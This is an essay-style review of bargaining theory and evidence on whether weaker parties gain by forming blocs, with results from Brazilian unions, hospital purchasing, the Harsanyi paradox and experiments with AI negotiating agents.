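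Lagos (2024) used this accident of timing in *Union Bargaining Power and the Amenity-Wage Tradeoff*. He collected all of Brazil's collective agreements, linked them to employment records, and compared how pay and conditions changed at workplaces with and without an active agreement. The ruling raised contracted wages by about 1.6 percent and had no significant effect on employment. Agreements also gained an average of 1.6 clauses.

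More clauses don't necessarily make workers better off, so Lagos estimated what the clauses were worth to them. He used workers' moves between employers, which indicate how attractive a job is beyond its pay. The benefits gained, such as help with food, childcare and transport, were worth about as much as a 1.3 percent wage rise. Measuring wages alone would have left out these benefits, which made up 45 percent of the total gain.

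This supports the claim that a better bargaining position can bring gains without any increase in skill. In the bargaining formula, the ruling raised the workers' fallback during a dispute. But the unions already existed, so Lagos did not measure the effect of forming one. He points out that quasi-experimental studies of unionisation find negligible effects on wages. A bloc with little leverage may achieve little, which would reconcile those findings with his.

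The employers also adapted. They kept the right to choose whom they employed and shifted towards workers with college degrees. Lagos suggests that this can reduce the gains for low-skilled workers. A manufacturer that has to pay a suppliers' bloc more could respond similarly by demanding higher quality and dropping the members that can't provide it.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals negotiate with a handful of manufacturers over identical products, so researchers can compare what different hospitals pay. Grennan's 2014 study covers coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold an artery open, at 96 American hospitals from January 2004 to June 2007. It has 10,098 monthly observations, each giving the price and quantity of one stent at one hospital.

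Grennan separated bargaining position from skill in two stages. He first used doctors' choices at different prices to estimate how much each stent was worth to each hospital compared with the alternatives. Together with the manufacturers' costs, these estimates determine the range of prices acceptable to both sides. He then attributed a hospital's place within that range to its *bargaining ability*, which corresponds to the weight $w$. Differences in ability accounted for 79 percent of the variation in prices across hospitals.

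This measure of ability includes anything that the model of competition leaves out, so 79 percent may be too high. But Grennan finds that ability has a large firm-specific component and changes over time in a way that suggests learning. Both findings make it look more like a real skill than a statistical residual.

The 79 percent figure comes from hospitals whose bargaining positions were already fairly similar. Skill explains most of the differences in price among them, which suggests that better negotiators would help more than a better position. But a bloc could change a hospital's position by more than the differences in the data, and we can't tell from the figure what would happen then.

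A hospital merger is a more direct test, because it turns two buyers into one. In *Mergers and Marginal Costs*, Craig, Grennan and Swanson (2020) used purchasing records from 2009 to 2015 for 37 important categories of supplies to compare cost trends at merging and non-merging hospitals. They matched the records to 855 general hospitals, which tended to be larger than average and probably paid more attention to costs.

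Hospitals acquired by another system saved 1.9 percent, or about $214,000 a year. Their acquirers saved nothing and may have paid slightly more. Craig and colleagues estimated a combined saving of 0.5 percent for a merger of two equally large hospitals. Merging hospitals often claim that they will pay the lower of their two previous prices on every product, but the realised savings were about 7 percent of what that would imply.

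The gains were larger where negotiation mattered most. Acquired hospitals paid 3.4 percent less for the same brands of expensive implants, and 5.9 percent less if the merger was local. Almost all of the saving on implants came from lower prices rather than a switch to cheaper brands. Craig and colleagues suggest that the work of merging may offset some of the benefits. For example, acquirers paid 1.7 percent more for implants, though that increase disappeared over longer periods.

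These results are close to what the example predicts, even though they look like evidence against countervailing power. A manufacturer with plenty of stents can sell to both hospitals, and a sale to one does not reduce what it earns from the other. Two deals are worth twice as much as one, so $v_1$ is half of $v_2$, and a bloc neither gains nor loses. The merger study is a weak test of the claim about substitutes because two hospitals are not substitutes for the manufacturer in the way that two makers of the same bolt are substitutes for a buyer who needs only one supply. It is a better guide to what customers can expect when they buy jointly from a seller that never runs out of stock.

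Buying jointly could even backfire. *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* (Grennan 2011), an earlier draft of Grennan's work on stents, finds that more uniform prices, which mergers and purchasing groups tend to bring, work against hospitals by softening competition among suppliers. Inderst and Montez (2019) reach a related result in theory. In their model, a larger buyer pays a *higher* price per unit if buyers have little bargaining power, and a lower price otherwise. They explain that size makes the buyer and the seller depend more on each other. This is a difficulty for the view, because the agents with the most to gain from an ally's help are also the most likely to have so little bargaining power that size raises the price they pay. In the simple example, skill does not affect whether to join, but Inderst and Montez show that this does not hold in general.

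### Cheaper organising, for both sides

Even a profitable bloc may never form if organising it takes too much effort. Suppose 10,000 residents could obtain $500,000 from a factory by acting together. Each would get $50, which few people would think worth several evenings of meetings. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Seb Krier, argues that AI agents could remove this obstacle. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining took little time or money.

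In Krier's example, the agents of 10,000 residents learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions. Almost instantly, they form a coalition, which he calls a "digital union", and name a non-negotiable collective price. In a research programme thesis for the British agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) similarly expects agents to make it easier to mobilise people, negotiate and check that others keep their word. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, add that agents could identify complaints that many users share and coordinate a joint exit from a service.

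The non-negotiable price in Krier's example would make skill less important, because an agent that won't change its price doesn't need to be good at bargaining. If A and B could credibly commit to a demand of 9, S would do better to accept and keep 1 than to refuse and get nothing. The bloc would then receive more than a highly skilled negotiator could expect. To do this, the bloc must know roughly what the deal is worth to S, and S must believe that the members would rather lose everything than accept 4. A strong agent could also make a final offer of its own, and might do so first.

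Krier describes how such a group could set its price. Homeowners facing a developer each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He claims that members do best by answering honestly, since everyone receives the same price and exaggerating only risks losing the deal. This is true of most members, but if the price has to satisfy everyone, the most reluctant homeowner sets it and can raise the payment by exaggerating. This case also differs from that of the competing suppliers. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, the consents are complements, so the group's main benefit is that the deal goes through at all.

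Agents make bargaining easier for the strong side too. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour people with better agents, and that agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do. Krier had compared agents to phones, because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and had proposed publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one. The results of Project Deal count against the comparison, because users of the cheaper model earned less and mostly didn't notice. Sharp and colleagues write that agents could make decentralised bargaining easier and strengthen grassroots groups, but that better-resourced actors could also use large numbers of sophisticated agents to overwhelm public consultations.

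Lower organising costs should help the small parties more, since a single manufacturer is already one party and has nobody to organise. But lower costs also make it cheaper for the manufacturer to search for suppliers outside the bloc. Suppose S's agent finds an outside deal worth $f$ to S, which S would accept only in place of both A and B. The bloc's income then falls to $w(v_2 - f)$. With a weight of 0.4, an outside deal worth 5 reduces that income from 4 to 2, which is no more than two skilled agents would get by negotiating separately. If the outside deal is worth 6, the bloc earns 1.6 and its members have gained nothing by joining. A coalition of two suppliers is therefore worth little if the buyer's agent can easily find a third, and the same fall in search costs that helps the suppliers find each other makes it more likely that the buyer's agent can.

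The stronger side may also own the platform where the agents negotiate. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that firms will also design and make money from agents, and that the results will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Pattison and colleagues report that online platforms already use technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits to keep out agents that act for users. Such a platform could prevent its customers' agents from negotiating on the site, however easily they can organise elsewhere.

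## The view that a bloc can leave its members worse off

Suppose three people can share $1 if they all agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. They are equally skilled, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one party, each party gets half, and the merged pair get a quarter each. Each of them has lost a twelfth of a dollar by merging, while the third person's share has risen from a third to a half.

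The game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out this possibility in 1977, and economists call it the *joint-bargaining paradox* or Harsanyi paradox. Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, works through the three-person case and proves a general version. Suppose $n$ equal parties must all agree, and $c$ of them merge. Their joint share changes from

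$$\frac{c}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{n-c+1},$$

which is smaller whenever $c$ is more than one and less than $n$. Every merger therefore loses unless it includes everybody. If five parties out of ten merge, their joint share falls from a half to a sixth.

### One voice in place of two

Before the merger, the third person needed two signatures, and either signatory could hold out for more. Now the third person needs only one. The pair have given up a veto, and the formula, which gives every bargainer equal weight, now counts them as one. Their combined bargaining weight falls from two-thirds to a half, although neither has become less skilled. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) cites a similar explanation by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues, in which the members swap several "rights to talk" for a single one,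 which helps the outsiders.

A merger can also backfire because it makes the members more dangerous. In another of Cave's examples, two players acting separately earn 2 each and a third earns 1. Each of the two has an aggressive move that isn't worth making alone. As a bloc they can make both moves at once, and would earn 6 between them if the third player didn't respond. The third player anticipates this and switches to a defensive move, which leaves the bloc with nothing and the third player with 2. The members would do better if they could promise restraint, but once they have merged nobody has reason to believe the promise.

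### The example with complements

The paradox applies to one strong agent and two weak ones when the weak ones are complements. Suppose again that S can create $v_2 = 10$ with both A and B, but that a deal with only one of them is now worth $v_1 = 2$ instead of 8. For example, A might make a lock and B its only key, each worth only a little as scrap without the other. The weak agents still have a weight of 0.4.

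If A and B bargain separately and prices stay fixed when one deal fails, each bargains over the 8 that it adds to the other's deal. Each gets 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so together they get 6.4 and S keeps 3.6. As a bloc they get 0.4 × 10 = 4, and S keeps 6. The bloc leaves them 2.4 worse off, the same amount they gained from it when $v_1$ was 8.

This happens because S loses 8 of the 10 it has at stake if either A or B refuses. If they negotiate separately, each can demand concessions for sparing S that loss of 8. As a bloc, they can make only one demand, for sparing S a loss of 10. An agent that the other side can't do without already has nearly all the leverage a bloc could offer, and if it joins one, it can no longer use that leverage separately from its partner.

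Even a more skilled bloc could leave its members worse off. A bloc as skilled as S would get 5, less than the 6.4 that two weak agents get in total by negotiating separately. To break even, the bloc would need a weight of 0.64, which would make it a clearly better negotiator than S.

Fixed prices exaggerate the loss, however. If the talks with A collapsed, S would have to pay B 3.2 for a deal now worth only 2, and would surely try to reopen it. If everyone can renegotiate after a breakdown, the separate agents get about 5.0 in total, so they lose about 1 by forming a bloc rather than 2.4. The bloc would then need a weight of about 0.5 to break even, which is roughly S's skill. With equal skill and $v_1 = 0$, the same calculation gives each of the three parties a third of the value when they bargain separately and each bloc member a quarter, as in Harsanyi's example.

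One danger of staying apart is that the agents' claims can add up to more than there is to share. If two indispensable agents each had a weight of 0.6, each would claim 6 out of 10, and no deal could satisfy them both. Under the formula, the claims of two agents with weights below one half can't exceed the total, so weak agents face less of this risk than strong ones. Real agents can still ask for more than the formula gives them, and then a bloc might be worth forming just to get a deal signed.

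### Syndicates that lose by forming

Economists had found groups that lose by organising before Harsanyi's book appeared. In *Disadvantageous Monopolies* (1973), Robert Aumann studied markets in which some traders are large and the rest are too small to matter individually. He looked at the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only among themselves. Cave describes an example in which the owners of a good combine into a monopoly and the core then contains two outcomes. One is the competitive outcome they would have had without combining, and the other, which depends on their monopoly, is worse for them.

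Aumann suspected that the core was the wrong tool. Cave quotes him as saying that the core is based on what a group can guarantee for itself, whereas a monopolist's power comes from "the harm he can cause by refusing to trade". Later work also narrowed the result. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) considers markets with one large trader and one type of small trader. It shows that a core outcome is at least as good for the monopolist as some competitive outcome if either the small traders share preferences of a particular regular kind or the core outcome treats them equally.

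But other work still found losses from combining. Postlewaite and Rosenthal (1974), in *Disadvantageous Syndicates*, gave an example in which, according to Cave, the disadvantage is obviously genuine. *Disadvantageous syndicates and stable cartels* (1987) gives a rationale for Aumann's paradox in a market with two complementary goods. Cave used the Shapley value, which Aumann had thought closer to the real source of a monopolist's power, and found that merging could still leave the members worse off.

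His example has three traders, each owning one unit of a different good. One good alone is worthless, any two together are worth 1, and all three are worth 4. The traders are in identical positions, so each has a Shapley value of 4/3, and any two have a combined value of 8/3, or about 2.67. If two of them merge, the pair contributes 1 when it joins first and 4 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 2.5, so merging leaves the two about 0.17 worse off.

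Cave also gives a version in which the goods complement each other less, so that all three are worth only 2 while each pair is still worth 1. Two traders then get 4/3 in total if they stay separate and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 if they merge, so merging helps them. The traders and their skill are the same in both versions. Merging leaves them worse off in the first because the last good adds 3, far more than the 1 that the second good adds. Applied to S, A and B, Cave's general test gives the rule from the previous section, that the bloc gains only if one deal is worth more than half as much as both.

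Cave produced mergers that leave their members worse off under each of five ways of solving a game, including the core, the Shapley value and Nash's bargaining solution. This makes it hard to dismiss the paradox as a defect of one formula.

### Cable television

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder describe a conventional wisdom that large buyers bargain better than small ones, but note that in theoretical work large buyers are not guaranteed discounts. Cable television is a useful test because local operators buy channels from the same suppliers and have often merged.

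Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, studied how such mergers change the operators' bargaining position. In their model, merging helps the buyers if each further buyer adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before (a *concave* surplus function) and hurts them if each adds more (a *convex* one).

The reasoning is the same as for A and B, with the channel in place of S. A small operator bargains as if every other operator had already signed, so it bargains over the last and most valuable addition to the channel's audience. Two merged operators bargain over the last two additions together, and the first is worth less than the second. A channel might have a convex function if, for example, national advertisers paid a premium for reaching almost the whole country.

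Chipty and Snyder used data on advertising revenue over time and estimated that the function was convex. They concluded that cable operators merged to become more efficient, not to strengthen their position against the channels. This is evidence that buyers can be complements from a seller's point of view, but it is only indirect evidence about bargaining, because inferring what the operators pay from advertising revenue depends on the model.

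More recent evidence on the fees themselves suggests the opposite. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimate that large distributors such as Comcast negotiate content fees about 25 percent lower than smaller firms do. Both findings could be right, because a large company can hire better negotiators and prepare more thoroughly, so it could pay less even if merging had weakened its position. In that case the discount would come from skill, and two small operators that merely agreed to bargain together would not get it.

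Size could also help in a way that Chipty and Snyder's curvature does not capture. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues show that two cable operators in separate towns, each facing its own local broadcaster, can gain by merging under certain conditions, even if nothing that happens in one town affects the value of a deal in the other. A merged operator that bargains in one town can count on its income from the other, so it has less to fear from a breakdown. Its two owners also split the risk of a breakdown, which can make both willing to bargain harder. This argument should matter most to small firms that concede too much because they can't afford to lose a contract. It requires the firms to share what they earn, which is a much closer tie than agreeing on a common price.

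### Giving the members their voices back

One reply to the paradox is that it holds only in some kinds of bargaining. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in what they call pure bargaining, where the parties either all agree or get nothing beyond their fallbacks. It can benefit them when smaller groups can also achieve something by themselves, as the suppliers of interchangeable bolts can.

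Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, write Chae and Heidhues's solution as a weighted Nash product. Each coalition has the same total weight, whatever its size, and divides it equally among its members. In Harsanyi's example, the outsider has a weight of 1/2 and each member of the pair has 1/4. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that several other solutions, proposed on quite different grounds, give the same division in pure bargaining. They add that the paradox matters less when members can't leave their coalition, as when countries, seen as coalitions of local governments, negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions.

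Vidal-Puga's reply removes the cause of the loss. In his procedure, each coalition picks one member at random to draft a proposal, and the other members vote on it. Once every coalition has a proposal that its members accept, one is selected at random and put to the other coalitions. If they reject it, either everyone starts again or the proposing coalition drops out. In an earlier version, each coalition had the same chance of selection. Vidal-Puga made the chance proportional to the number of members, so that joining a coalition doesn't reduce anyone's chance of making a proposal.

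In Harsanyi's example, the merged pair now propose two times out of three and can expect two-thirds of the dollar, the same as when they bargained separately. In the version published in 2012, Vidal-Puga states that the paradox disappears for *convex games*, in which a party adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. The lock-and-key example is a convex game.

He also applies the rule to a three-person economy that Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis devised, in which two people bargain jointly against a third. If the two are fully informed, each gets 1.22 when bargaining separately and 1.25 as a bloc with one voice. If they have private information and an incentive to misreport it, they can achieve less together, and forming a bloc with one voice lowers each one's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. If both keep their rights to talk within the bloc, each one's payoff rises to 1.167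 instead. Forming a bloc may therefore hurt members who can't rely on what they tell one another, even if it would help them were they better informed.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, reduce the disagreement to one number. They derive a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with $c$ members is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is zero or more. Against a single outsider of equal skill, a pair in Harsanyi's example gets

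$$\frac{2^{\alpha}}{2^{\alpha}+1}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the bloc's share is a half, and the full paradox holds. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is about 59 percent, still less than the two-thirds the pair had apart. The pair breaks even at $\alpha = 1$ and gains when $\alpha$ is larger. So members can lose by forming a bloc even when it has more say than one person.

In the lock-and-key example, doubling the voice of the weak agents' bloc would raise its weight from 0.4 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. The table shows what A and B would receive in total.

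| Arrangement | Prices fixed if one deal fails | Prices renegotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Bloc with one voice | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bloc with two voices | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The right to talk turns the loss into a gain if the parties can renegotiate, and only reduces it if they can't.

This reply is weak because the bloc doesn't choose how many turns it gets. If S's agent trades offers with a single spokesman for A and B, the bloc gets every second turn, however many firms it represents. A marketplace could give turns in proportion to membership, but that rule is easy to abuse. Vidal-Puga describes a case in which two people divide a total of 1, and one of them brings along a third who contributes nothing. That person and the newcomer together get 2/3, where the person alone would have got 1/2. He defends this result by comparing the pair to a negotiator who has to check with a spouse,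 so that the other side must convince two people. But software agents are easy to copy, so under such a rule S could enter several copies of its own agent and take back whatever A and B had gained.

Chae and Heidhues find that forming a bloc leaves its members worse off only in some situations. The size-based rules of Vidal-Puga and of Chae and Moulin can prevent this loss, but only where the other side has to bargain under those rules. A bloc has more control over its own rules for accepting an offer. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each of which needs a set majority of its members to ratify the deal. A group's total share rises with the majority required and doesn't depend on the group's size. A bloc could therefore require more of its members to approve a deal and so recover some of its lost leverage.

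### Before pooling

Two weak agents can decide whether to form a bloc by asking how much the strong agent would lose if only one of them walked away. If the loss is less than half the value of the whole deal, the two are substitutes and should pool. If it is more than half, they should negotiate separately, unless they can keep separate voices inside the bloc or expect separate talks to collapse. A larger group under fixed prices can add up what the strong agent would lose from each member leaving alone, and compare the sum with what it would lose if they all left together.

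A bloc can help some weaker agents and hurt others. Suppose a manufacturer needs a chip that only one supplier makes and a bolt that either of two suppliers can provide, and the finished product is worth 10. With weights of 0.4 and fixed prices, the chipmaker gets 4 alone and the competing bolt makers get nothing. The bolt makers gain by forming a bloc, which gets them 4 between them and leaves the chipmaker with its 4. If the chipmaker joins as well, all three have only 4 to share, so it does better to stay out.

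## The view that the stronger agent keeps its lead in a group

In the last two sections' calculations, S had the same advantage in skill whether it faced one agent or two. That may understate its advantage in a group, where a skilled negotiator can choose whom to approach first, draft the proposal that everyone else reacts to, and leave out anyone who asks for too much. But the weak agents can refuse a deal together. Experiments with groups of AI agents give some idea of which effect is larger, and most so far favour the stronger agent.

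### Three games with up to ten agents

The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, in which Joie Zhang and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games. They varied the number of agents, how far the agents' interests conflicted, the agents' capability (measured by LMArena rating), and how much text a model could use for reasoning. Zhang's Princeton senior thesis, dated April 2026, has the same title and covers the same three types of game.

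In item allocation, agents divide a set of goods. In treaty bargaining, which the thesis calls diplomatic accord negotiation, they settle the terms of an agreement. In participatory budgeting, they decide which shared projects to fund.

In an invented example based on the first game, a strong agent values a lamp at 8 and a chair at 2, while a weak agent values each at 5. If the strong agent takes the lamp and the weak agent takes the chair, their gains add up to 13. If they do the reverse, the total is only 7. But if both agents value the lamp at 8 and the chair at 2, the total is 10 however they divide the goods, and an agent who gets only the chair gains just 2. Good negotiating can add less to the total when the agents' interests conflict more, which fits the thesis's finding that more competition lowers the agents' total payoff.

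The thesis uses an *exploitation index* to tell whether a strong agent takes more than its fair share. The index compares results with a fairness benchmark, which for the first two games is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains. In the lamp-and-chair case with different tastes, that outcome gives the lamp to the strong agent and the chair to the weak one, so their benchmarks are 8 and 5. If the strong agent persuades the weak one to give up both goods, the strong agent gets 10, which is 2 above its benchmark, and the weak agent ends up 5 below its own.

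Participatory budgeting needs a different benchmark because everyone can benefit from a funded project regardless of who paid for it. The thesis uses *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each party pays for a shared good in proportion to what one more unit of it is worth to that party. Suppose three firms build a road, and at the best length the last kilometre costs 12 and is worth 6 to one firm and 3 to each of the others. Under this rule, the first firm should pay half the bill and the others a quarter each. If the first firm persuades the others to split the bill equally, it saves 2 on every kilometre at their expense.

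Zhang and colleagues find that greater capability raises both the agents' joint efficiency and the amount that stronger agents extract from weaker ones. They place the point at which play turns from fair to exploitative within the current range of frontier models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because the larger surplus may not make up for the weaker side's smaller share.

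More reasoning did not reliably produce better bargaining results, so the owner of a weak agent can't count on closing the gap by paying for more thinking time. Zhang and colleagues add, in another version of their abstract, that the effect of capability becomes non-monotone at high competition, meaning that a more capable model no longer always does better. If this result extends to haggling over price alone, which is about as competitive as bargaining gets, a general rating may be a particularly poor guide to who will win.

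Gaps in capability affected the three games differently. The paper reports that outcomes in treaty bargaining were the most stable as the gap widened, but the thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty bargaining. Both could be true if a stronger agent takes an unfair share in treaty bargaining but that share grows only slowly as the gap widens. The paper's results may also have replaced an earlier impression based on fewer games.

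Requiring every party to sign a treaty could plausibly protect weak agents, because each can withhold its signature, like the makers of the lock and the key in the previous section. That leverage requires little skill. But this explanation fits the paper's result better than the thesis's, so it is only a guess.

According to the thesis, poor coordination is the main limit in participatory budgeting when money is scarce. Suppose three agents have 4 each, and every project costs 10. A project goes ahead only if all three back it, so an agent that holds out for its own favourite can leave everyone with nothing. A strong agent also loses when that happens, so there is less for it to exploit.

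### How a lead could grow with the group

The thesis describes its results for more than two agents as preliminary. They suggest that an advantage in capability "can persist, and sometimes strengthen, through focal-point and coalition dynamics". The quoted claim leaves open how often this happens and how large the effect is.

A *focal point* is an outcome that people settle on because it stands out, even if others would serve them equally well. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea, asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand, and many chose Grand Central Station. Bargainers face a similar problem when they have to converge on one of many divisions that would be better than no deal.

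Suppose a strong agent, S, and two weaker agents, A and B, have 10 to divide and all must agree. S opens by proposing 5 for itself and 2.5 for each of the others, arguing that it found the opportunity. A wants to divide the money according to cost, and B wants equal thirds. As long as A and B argue for different alternatives, S's proposal is the easiest to settle on. In a group of ten, an agent that wants to replace the proposal has to win over eight others besides S. A strong agent that quickly produces a complete, well-argued plan could therefore gain more influence as the group grows.

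Focal points can also protect weak agents, because an equal split is the most obvious focal point and asking for one takes little skill. The strong agent benefits only if it can make some other division look more natural, which should be easier when the agents are negotiating over dates, volumes and warranties than when they are dividing a sum of money.

Coalitions could help the strong agent because it can join one. In the example with substitutes, S can offer A a deal and point out that B is also available. A has reason to accept quickly, since an agent that S leaves out gets nothing. Each additional weak agent is another possible partner for S, and an agent that is good at reading others should also be good at picking the one that will accept the least. Adding weak agents therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen their side.

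A high exploitation index in a group wouldn't prove that skill was the cause. The Nash solution for three parties is based only on their fallbacks, so it gives S, A and B 3.3 each out of 10. When A and B bargain separately under fixed prices, S gets 8.4, about 5.1 more than that benchmark. But S would get 8 even if all three were equally skilled, because it can make a valuable deal with either of the others. Only 0.4 of the excess comes from skill. In games where some agents can reach a deal without the rest, researchers need to compare the strong agent's result with what an agent of ordinary skill would get in the same position.

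### Groups of equals and mixed groups

Many experiments on group bargaining use homogeneous groups, with no stronger agent. They can't show whether such an agent would keep its lead, but they do reveal habits it could exploit.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value of between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both gain when the first sells it to the second for green chips at any price in between. Players took turns proposing trades, and if both of the others accepted, one was chosen at random to complete the exchange.

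The players were 216 people, agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian programs. The programs kept estimates of the other players' values and proposed the trades with the largest expected gain for themselves. Other players often rejected these offers, but groups of the programs still reached 74 to 80 percent of the greatest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, the language models reached as much as 62 percent and people 59 percent. The language models made conservative offers that gave away much of the surplus, and other language models usually accepted them.

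When copies of the same model trade, the group loses nothing through this generosity, because whatever one copy gives away another receives. A Bayesian program in such a group would probably keep what it was given and offer little back. Its method assumes that the others will accept any trade that leaves them better off, which is close to how the language models behaved. Qian and colleagues did not test this, because all their groups were homogeneous. Both language models date from 2024.

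In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had AI models play a game based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*, in which players trade resources, turn them into more valuable ones and bid in sealed auctions for long-term assets. In some games one model controlled every player, and in a tournament of 20 games different models played against each other.

Stronger models generally did better, both with copies of themselves and in mixed games. Among copies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Strong models remained competitive in the mixed games, so their success did not depend on having equally capable partners. The rankings in the two settings were not identical. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model that does well among copies may overpay in auctions or accept poor trades against unfamiliar opponents, while a more assertive bargainer may do better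 in mixed games than expected from its results among copies.

Self-play was also an unreliable guide in Liang and Xu's two-party negotiations, so they advise firms to simulate the specific pairing before delegating to an agent. A firm joining a group negotiation would presumably have to simulate the whole group, which is harder because the firm may not know who else will take part.

The tournament gives only modest support to the view that strong agents keep their lead. Twenty games is a small number for a contest that depends partly on chance. The ratings are also based on who finished ahead of whom, and in an economy where trade creates value, a model can finish ahead by running its production well. A weak agent might lose to such a model and still earn more than it would have among other weak agents.

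Records of games between copies of the same agent show weak bargaining. In one game, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted, but it accepted the first reasonable offer without asking the others to bid. An opponent that seeks competing bids can easily exploit an agent that bargains this way.

Weak agents also had little opportunity to organise in these games. Trades were binding, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the environment does not model conditional agreements or non-binding promises. A pact between A and B would have to be conditional, since A agrees to refuse S only if B does the same. The players could discuss such a pact, but the rules gave them no way to make it binding.

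### One trained seller and several buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a strong agent that sells a single product and can choose among several buyers. Each buyer has a secret budget and sees only its own conversation with the seller. The main version has three buyers. The seller can send up to three messages to each but only seven in total, so it has to work out which buyer can pay the most before it runs out.

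Liu and colleagues trained the seller by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. The seller's score was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price, or zero if there was no deal. It lost a point for breaking its instructions, for example by selling below cost. The buyers ran on the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, in a version the researchers had already trained to bargain one-on-one.

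One of the test products was a bag for a baby's pushchair with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The buyers' budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The trained seller approached each buyer and asked for the list price. Two barely raised their offers, while the one with the largest budget went from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model spoke to only one buyer in a separate game with this product and sold at $19.00.

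The difference was nearly as large across 128 products that the seller had not seen in training.

| Seller, facing three buyers | Talks that ended in a deal | Part of the cost-to-list gap captured per deal | Deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |

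GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 2.94 of the three buyers but often sold to the wrong one. Having several buyers was of limited use because GPT-5.1 couldn't tell them apart or wait for the best one to raise its offer.

Against five buyers, the trained seller captured even more per deal, 77 percent, but closed only 71 percent of its talks. Its average score was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. With three buyers, the scores had been 0.58 and 0.12. These results don't show that a larger group of buyers reduces a strong seller's lead over other sellers, because Liu and colleagues changed several other conditions at the same time. In particular, they let the buyers choose their own opening offers. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64 percent of the time, which made that buyer easier for every seller to find.

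The seller's advantage in this experiment came from specialised training. The seller ran on the same base model as its buyers and did better than general models with up to a trillion parameters. Two small suppliers could face a similar opponent if a large manufacturer trained a modest model on its own purchasing records.

The results also show how much buyers can lose by staying isolated. With only one item for sale, the buyers are perfect substitutes, which is the case where a bloc helped most in the earlier calculations. Suppose the buyers of the pushchair bag had known one another's budgets and agreed that only the one with $25.83 would bid and then resell the bag to the one with $38.37. The seller could not have got more than $25.83, at least $6.67 less than it did. The plan would fail if the seller refused to sell at that price, and competition law often forbids rival buyers from making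 such arrangements. The trained seller never faced such a plan because the buyers were kept in separate conversations and could not coordinate.

### Rivals on the strong agent's own side

A strong agent can also lose its lead without any coalition against it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which carriers compete to move shippers' goods. The researchers wrote nine negotiating programs, ranging from fixed rules to policies trained by reinforcement learning, and put a version of each on both sides of the market. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired them, with shippers preferring the carrier that had agreed to the lowest price. A carrier could therefore negotiate a high price and lose the job to a cheaper rival.

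The researchers had trained one of the learned policies against a single opponent at a time, with no rivals competing for the deal. Its reward was higher for a better price and zero for a failed negotiation. With nine carriers and nine shippers, it won work as a carrier in 62 percent of negotiations and was among the most profitable programs. When the researchers removed two carriers, its rate rose to 84 percent and it beat all eight rivals. When they removed two shippers instead, the rate fell to 16 percent.

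The policy still bargained well on the jobs it won. When shippers were scarce, its margin over the reference price averaged $41, counting the times it got no work as zero. Its average for each job it won was about $250, more than in either of the other conditions. It had learned to hold out for a high price, which stopped working once shippers had enough alternatives.

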